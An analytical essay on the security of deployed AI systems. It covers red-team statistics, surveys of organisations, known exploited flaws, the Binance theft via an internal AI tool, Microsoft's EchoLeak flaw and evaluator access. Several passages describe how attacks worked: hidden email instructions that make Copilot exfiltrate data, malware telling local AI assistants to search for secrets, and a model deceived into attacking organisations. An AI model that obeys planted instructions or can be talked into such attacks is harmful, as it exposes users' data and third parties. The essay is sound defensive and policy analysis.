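Suppose a red team sends a company's email assistant 100 messages containing planted instructions, and two of them make it leak a file. If criminals send 5,000 similar messages a year, the company should expect about 100 leaks. Leaking a canteen menu would cost it nothing, but leaking a customer list might cost $50,000, so the yearly loss could be anywhere from zero to $5 million. The number of leaks is also uncertain, because two successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 0.2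 and 7 per cent, or between 12 and 350 leaks a year. To estimate its losses more precisely, the company needs to know which files its assistant can open and whether anyone is sending such messages.

### The attackers that researchers assume

Academic researchers tend to start with the attacks that a model's mathematics allows. Many of their experiments assume that the attacker can change individual pixels in an image, which Musser and colleagues cite as an example of an unrealistic threat. A thief in front of a shop's camera can change his clothes but cannot edit individual pixels in the camera's image. By some counts, research on attacking and defending models made up less than 1 per cent of academic AI research when Musser and colleagues wrote, and most of it dealt with a few types of attack.

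Security teams start with the attacks they have already faced. "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box," one analyst told Siva Kumar and colleagues, meaning deceptive emails written for a particular employee and malicious software on that employee's computer. Attacks on models seemed futuristic to this analyst.

Both approaches have limits, because researchers can spend years on an attack that no criminal needs, and a security team can't learn from an attack it has never noticed. Participants in the workshop that Musser and colleagues reported on expected real attacks wherever defeating a model would bring clear profit to criminals or a strategic advantage to a state. A company can therefore ask what an attacker would want from its system and whether fooling the model is the easiest way to get it. Most criminals will steal an employee's password instead if that is easier.

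### What organisations knew in 2020 and 2022

The Microsoft team behind *Adversarial Machine Learning* interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, 18 of them large. All 28 said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business. Only six were ready to assign staff to it, and only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Three said they secured their machine-learning systems and 22 said they didn't, while three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. (The paper's introduction says that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools, but its detailed results support 22 of 25.)

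Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked which single attack would hurt each organisation most. Poisoning was the answer in ten cases and model theft in six. The researchers suspected that poisoning came first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post abuse in 2016. One financial company mentioned Tay specifically. Nobody chose an attack through the ordinary software that a machine-learning system depends on. Many security analysts assumed that the makers of popular machine-learning libraries had already tested them against attackers.

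The sample was small, included no startups and came mostly from the United States and Europe. The study measured how prepared organisations were, not how often anyone had attacked them. The paper mentions that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla had faced some kind of attack on their models, but the best-known Tesla case was a demonstration by researchers, who used stickers on a closed course.

In their report on the July 2022 workshop, Musser and colleagues wrote that attacks on deep-learning systems had so far occurred mostly in research settings, with some evidence of real hackers exploiting them. Older kinds of machine learning had faced real attackers for much longer, since spammers had been evading filters for decades.

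The low number didn't reassure the participants. Most of what anyone knew came from academics, security companies and firms testing their own products. Nobody systematically tracked which organisations ran which models, and many security teams lacked the expertise to recognise an attack on one. Companies that did notice an attack rarely told anyone. The participants expected the problem to stay mostly unnoticed until long after attackers had succeeded.

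### Attacks on record by late 2026

CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, the US government's main list of flaws that attackers have used, now includes flaws in AI software, such as the Ray flaw added in August 2026. An earlier entry is for Langflow, a free tool for building AI agents, which ran code from anyone who could reach it over a network, without requiring a password. Langflow's developers released a fix on 31 March 2025. The security company Horizon3.ai published the technical details on 9 April, and CISA listed the flaw as exploited 26 days later, on 5 May. In June, Trend Micro reported that criminals were using the flaw to add servers to a network of hijacked machines.

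Ray and Langflow are ordinary software. Neither attack required fooling a model, and a password check would have been an effective barrier to both. In 2020, none of the organisations in the Microsoft interviews had named this kind of attack as its main worry.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue is a poor guide to attacks on models themselves. CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence shows that attackers have exploited it, and users can take a clear action in response. Most jailbreaks have no identifier and no patch, so they would not qualify even if criminals used them every day.

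Companies' own reports fill part of this gap. In November 2025, Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding assistant, Claude Code, into attacking about 30 organisations, a few of them successfully. According to Anthropic, the group had told the model that the work was defensive and for a security firm. The victims of this jailbreak had no part in choosing or running the model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them, a practice similar to model extraction. Both reports come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check its logs.

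Other attackers want only to use models at an organisation's expense or to reach its internal data. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, disclosed that in March someone had stolen a key to its account for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public servers and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

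Incident databases mix attacks on AI systems with very different cases, so counting all their entries would not measure how often AI systems are attacked. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* (2026), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, describes a $4.7 million theft from a blockchain project. The attackers reportedly used AI tools to find weaknesses in old code, but they were not attacking an AI system. OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026) describes models that stopped fraud. Both summaries are marked as AI-generated.

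The 2022 description is therefore out of date for AI systems as a whole. Attackers exploit the software around models, jailbreak models to attack other people, and copy models' answers on a large scale. Prompt injections still can't be counted reliably, because a successful one can look like an assistant working normally.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, an accusation that North Korea rejects, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*. Part of the attack went through one of Binance's AI tools.

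Binance published its account of the attack on 3 November. The attack began in June, when an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets clicked on a search advertisement and downloaded a tampered version of a common programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallet team. In September, they invited a second engineer to interviews for a fake job and gave him an assignment that installed malware on his work computer.

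*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) recounts that on 20 October the attackers accessed an internal AI tool from the second engineer's computer and used it to compromise the machines of the first engineer and a third colleague. On the first engineer's machine they found a credential that let them deploy new software. Nine days later, they used the credential from the third engineer's computer to start the theft. They moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets in four minutes.

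Binance has not explained how the tool helped the attackers reach the other two machines. They may have used permissions the second engineer already had, exploited an ordinary software flaw, or given the tool instructions it should not have followed. Each would call for a different repair. Binance says it has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests access was part of the problem but doesn't rule out the other explanations.

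The tool's contribution to the $6.3 billion loss is also unknown, and attributing the whole sum to an AI flaw would go far beyond the evidence. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that every other step was conventional and needed no model. The attackers might have reached the two machines by another route. The credential that let them install software near the wallets would have been dangerous no matter who stole it or how.

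Attackers had used victims' own AI before this theft. In August 2025, criminals hid malicious code in Nx, a widely used programming tool, and the code instructed AI assistants already installed on victims' computers to search for passwords and other secrets. Segal calls this technique the new element in the later theft, and describes that theft as the first large incident in which the question has come up publicly, which may be true for thefts of that size.

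Before Binance released its account, a Korean lawyer guessed that the thieves had probably used AI hacking tools, because the exchange was so well defended. Binance's account doesn't support this. But 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* also warned that attackers can abuse the legitimate accounts and permissions a company gives its AI agents, so the company must check both who is logged in and whether it has permitted the task. That advice fits this attack, which came from a real employee's computer.

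### A flaw in Copilot with no known victims

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw, which they later named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send private information to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything.

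Microsoft assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-32711, rated it critical with a severity score of 9.3, and repaired it on its own servers in May. Aim published its findings in June. Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

Microsoft's statement that there were no victims is stronger evidence than a similar one from the maker of downloaded software would be, because Microsoft runs the service and can search its records. But the search would have to distinguish malicious retrievals from the millions of ordinary ones that Copilot performs, and only Microsoft can do it, so nobody outside the company can confirm the statement.

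A company should change the priority of a flaw as evidence arrives. The table follows EchoLeak through each stage and lists the evidence that should lead a company to treat such a flaw as more urgent.

| Stage | What happened with EchoLeak | Evidence that should raise the priority |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | One email from a stranger could expose private data | The attack needs no special access, works often and requires nothing from the victim |
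| Vendor's check | Microsoft confirmed the flaw and rated it critical | The attack works with default settings, or on other companies' products |
| Repair | Microsoft changed its hosted service | A reworded attack still succeeds |
| Publication | Aim described the attack after the repair | Working attack code circulates, or attackers start looking for exposed systems |
| Afterwards | Microsoft reported no affected customers | An investigator confirms a victim, or CISA lists the flaw as exploited |

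EchoLeak deserved urgent treatment at the first stage, although no attacker was known to have used it, because the potential loss was large, the attack took little effort and anyone could send the email. Waiting for a confirmed victim makes more sense when an attack needs rare skill or physical access, or when the worst result is minor. The Langflow case shows how little time a company may have once the details of an easy attack are public.

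A flaw's priority can also fall, for instance when a deployer removes the assistant's access to private files. A security team that rates flaws only by the red team's success rate would miss this, because the rate might not change.

### Legal protection for outside testers

Outside testers can supply much of this evidence only if they can accept the legal risk. The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing or damaging a computer without authorisation. Musser and colleagues point out that many attacks on models don't require a break-in. A customer who jailbreaks a chatbot through her own account has permission to use the service. But the Act defines damage broadly enough to include any impairment of a system's integrity, so someone who tests whether a live model can be poisoned might violate it.

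The 2022 workshop advised against a new crime of "AI hacking", because a broad definition could catch innocent people, as critics say the existing law has done. In the same year, the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't prevent a company from suing. It covers testing for security flaws, so a researcher who checks whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, or treats one ethnic group worse than another, can't be sure that it applies. A provider can also close the account of anyone who breaks its usage rules, which a jailbreak test usually does.

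A vendor can remove most of this uncertainty with a safe harbor, but few vendors in the Edinburgh study offered one in a policy that mentioned AI.

New US state laws don't help security researchers much. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviews ten bills on advanced AI from seven states. Four have become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten makes researchers liable, and none contains a safe harbor for authorised security research that uses an advanced model.

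This gap affects people who use AI to test other systems, including other AI systems. Developers must plan for the risk that their models will assist a major cyberattack, which gives them another reason to refuse requests that look like hacking, even from a tester with written permission. Disclose.io calls this an inference and notes that AI companies were already refusing such requests. It prefers Connecticut's wording, which counts an act as a cyberattack only if the person lacked authorisation or exceeded it. Even under that wording, developers can still refuse to help authorised testers.

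### What embedded evaluators may publish

Some testers now work inside AI companies, which gives them access that outsiders lack but also makes them subject to the company's terms. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets, but that evaluators could examine that material and publish reasoned conclusions. It also said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

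*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

METR's first publications under high access show how these terms work in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended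 on the missing material. METR also listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

A published report that acknowledges its redactions is much better than a confidential one, because readers know that something is missing. But METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. Outsiders most need to see evidence when experts could reasonably interpret it in different ways, but here they have to rely on METR's judgement.

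METR has used its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A company with a veto might have withheld that second opinion.

OpenAI announced similar arrangements in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will each work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request, but not require, publication delays. An assessor that wants to be invited back may still find it hard to refuse. This could lead Transluce to depart from its usual practice of publishing within 60 days.

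These evaluators mostly assess risks from a company's models and research, not individual security flaws. If they found a flaw that endangered customers, a company with broad redaction rights might be able to hide it. Agreements should therefore let evaluators warn the people affected.

### Whether red teaming holds anyone to account

RSAC's *Coordinated Disclosure for ML* (2024), the summary of a talk at a large security conference, describes red teaming as "a validation step, not an accountability mechanism". "Validation" slightly overstates what red teaming can show, since a red team that finds nothing may have missed a vulnerability.

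A finding doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. Mindgard's report about Cursor was accurate and reproducible from the first day, but Cursor's developer still went about seven months without a public fix. At DEF CON, a finding about legal advice led to a change in OLMo's documentation but not in the model.

Vendors also often make no promise that they can be held to. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could verify or falsify. She is writing about the danger that people lose control of AI, where measurement is especially hard, but ordinary security has the same problem. One demonstration can disprove a vendor's claim that its email assistant never sends a file to a new address without asking, but it can't disprove a claim that the vendor takes security seriously.

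Accountability therefore has to come from what happens after the test. For the email assistant that leaked a file twice in 100 attempts, someone with the authority to change or withdraw it should have to decide what to do by a fixed date and record the reasons, even if the decision is to accept the risk. After a repair, people who didn't build the assistant should retest it with the original messages and new attacks. Deployers should learn of any remaining risk. For the vendor to be accountable to anyone but itself, a customer, regulator or court must be able to see the record and impose some consequence if the vendor ignored the finding.

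Publishing red-team results can put some pressure on a company to fix flaws, because customers can leave and journalists can ask questions. This works better for a coding assistant with many competitors than for an insurer's fraud model. The insurer's claimants would benefit more if a regulator could demand the test results.

A company might respond to such duties by testing less, since it can't be blamed for ignoring a flaw it never found. This objection is serious, and punishing companies for every flaw they find would strengthen it. Lawmakers could instead require a minimum amount of testing for high-stakes systems and reserve penalties for failing to respond to the flaws found. A company that found 40 flaws and dealt with them properly would then be better off than one that avoided testing.
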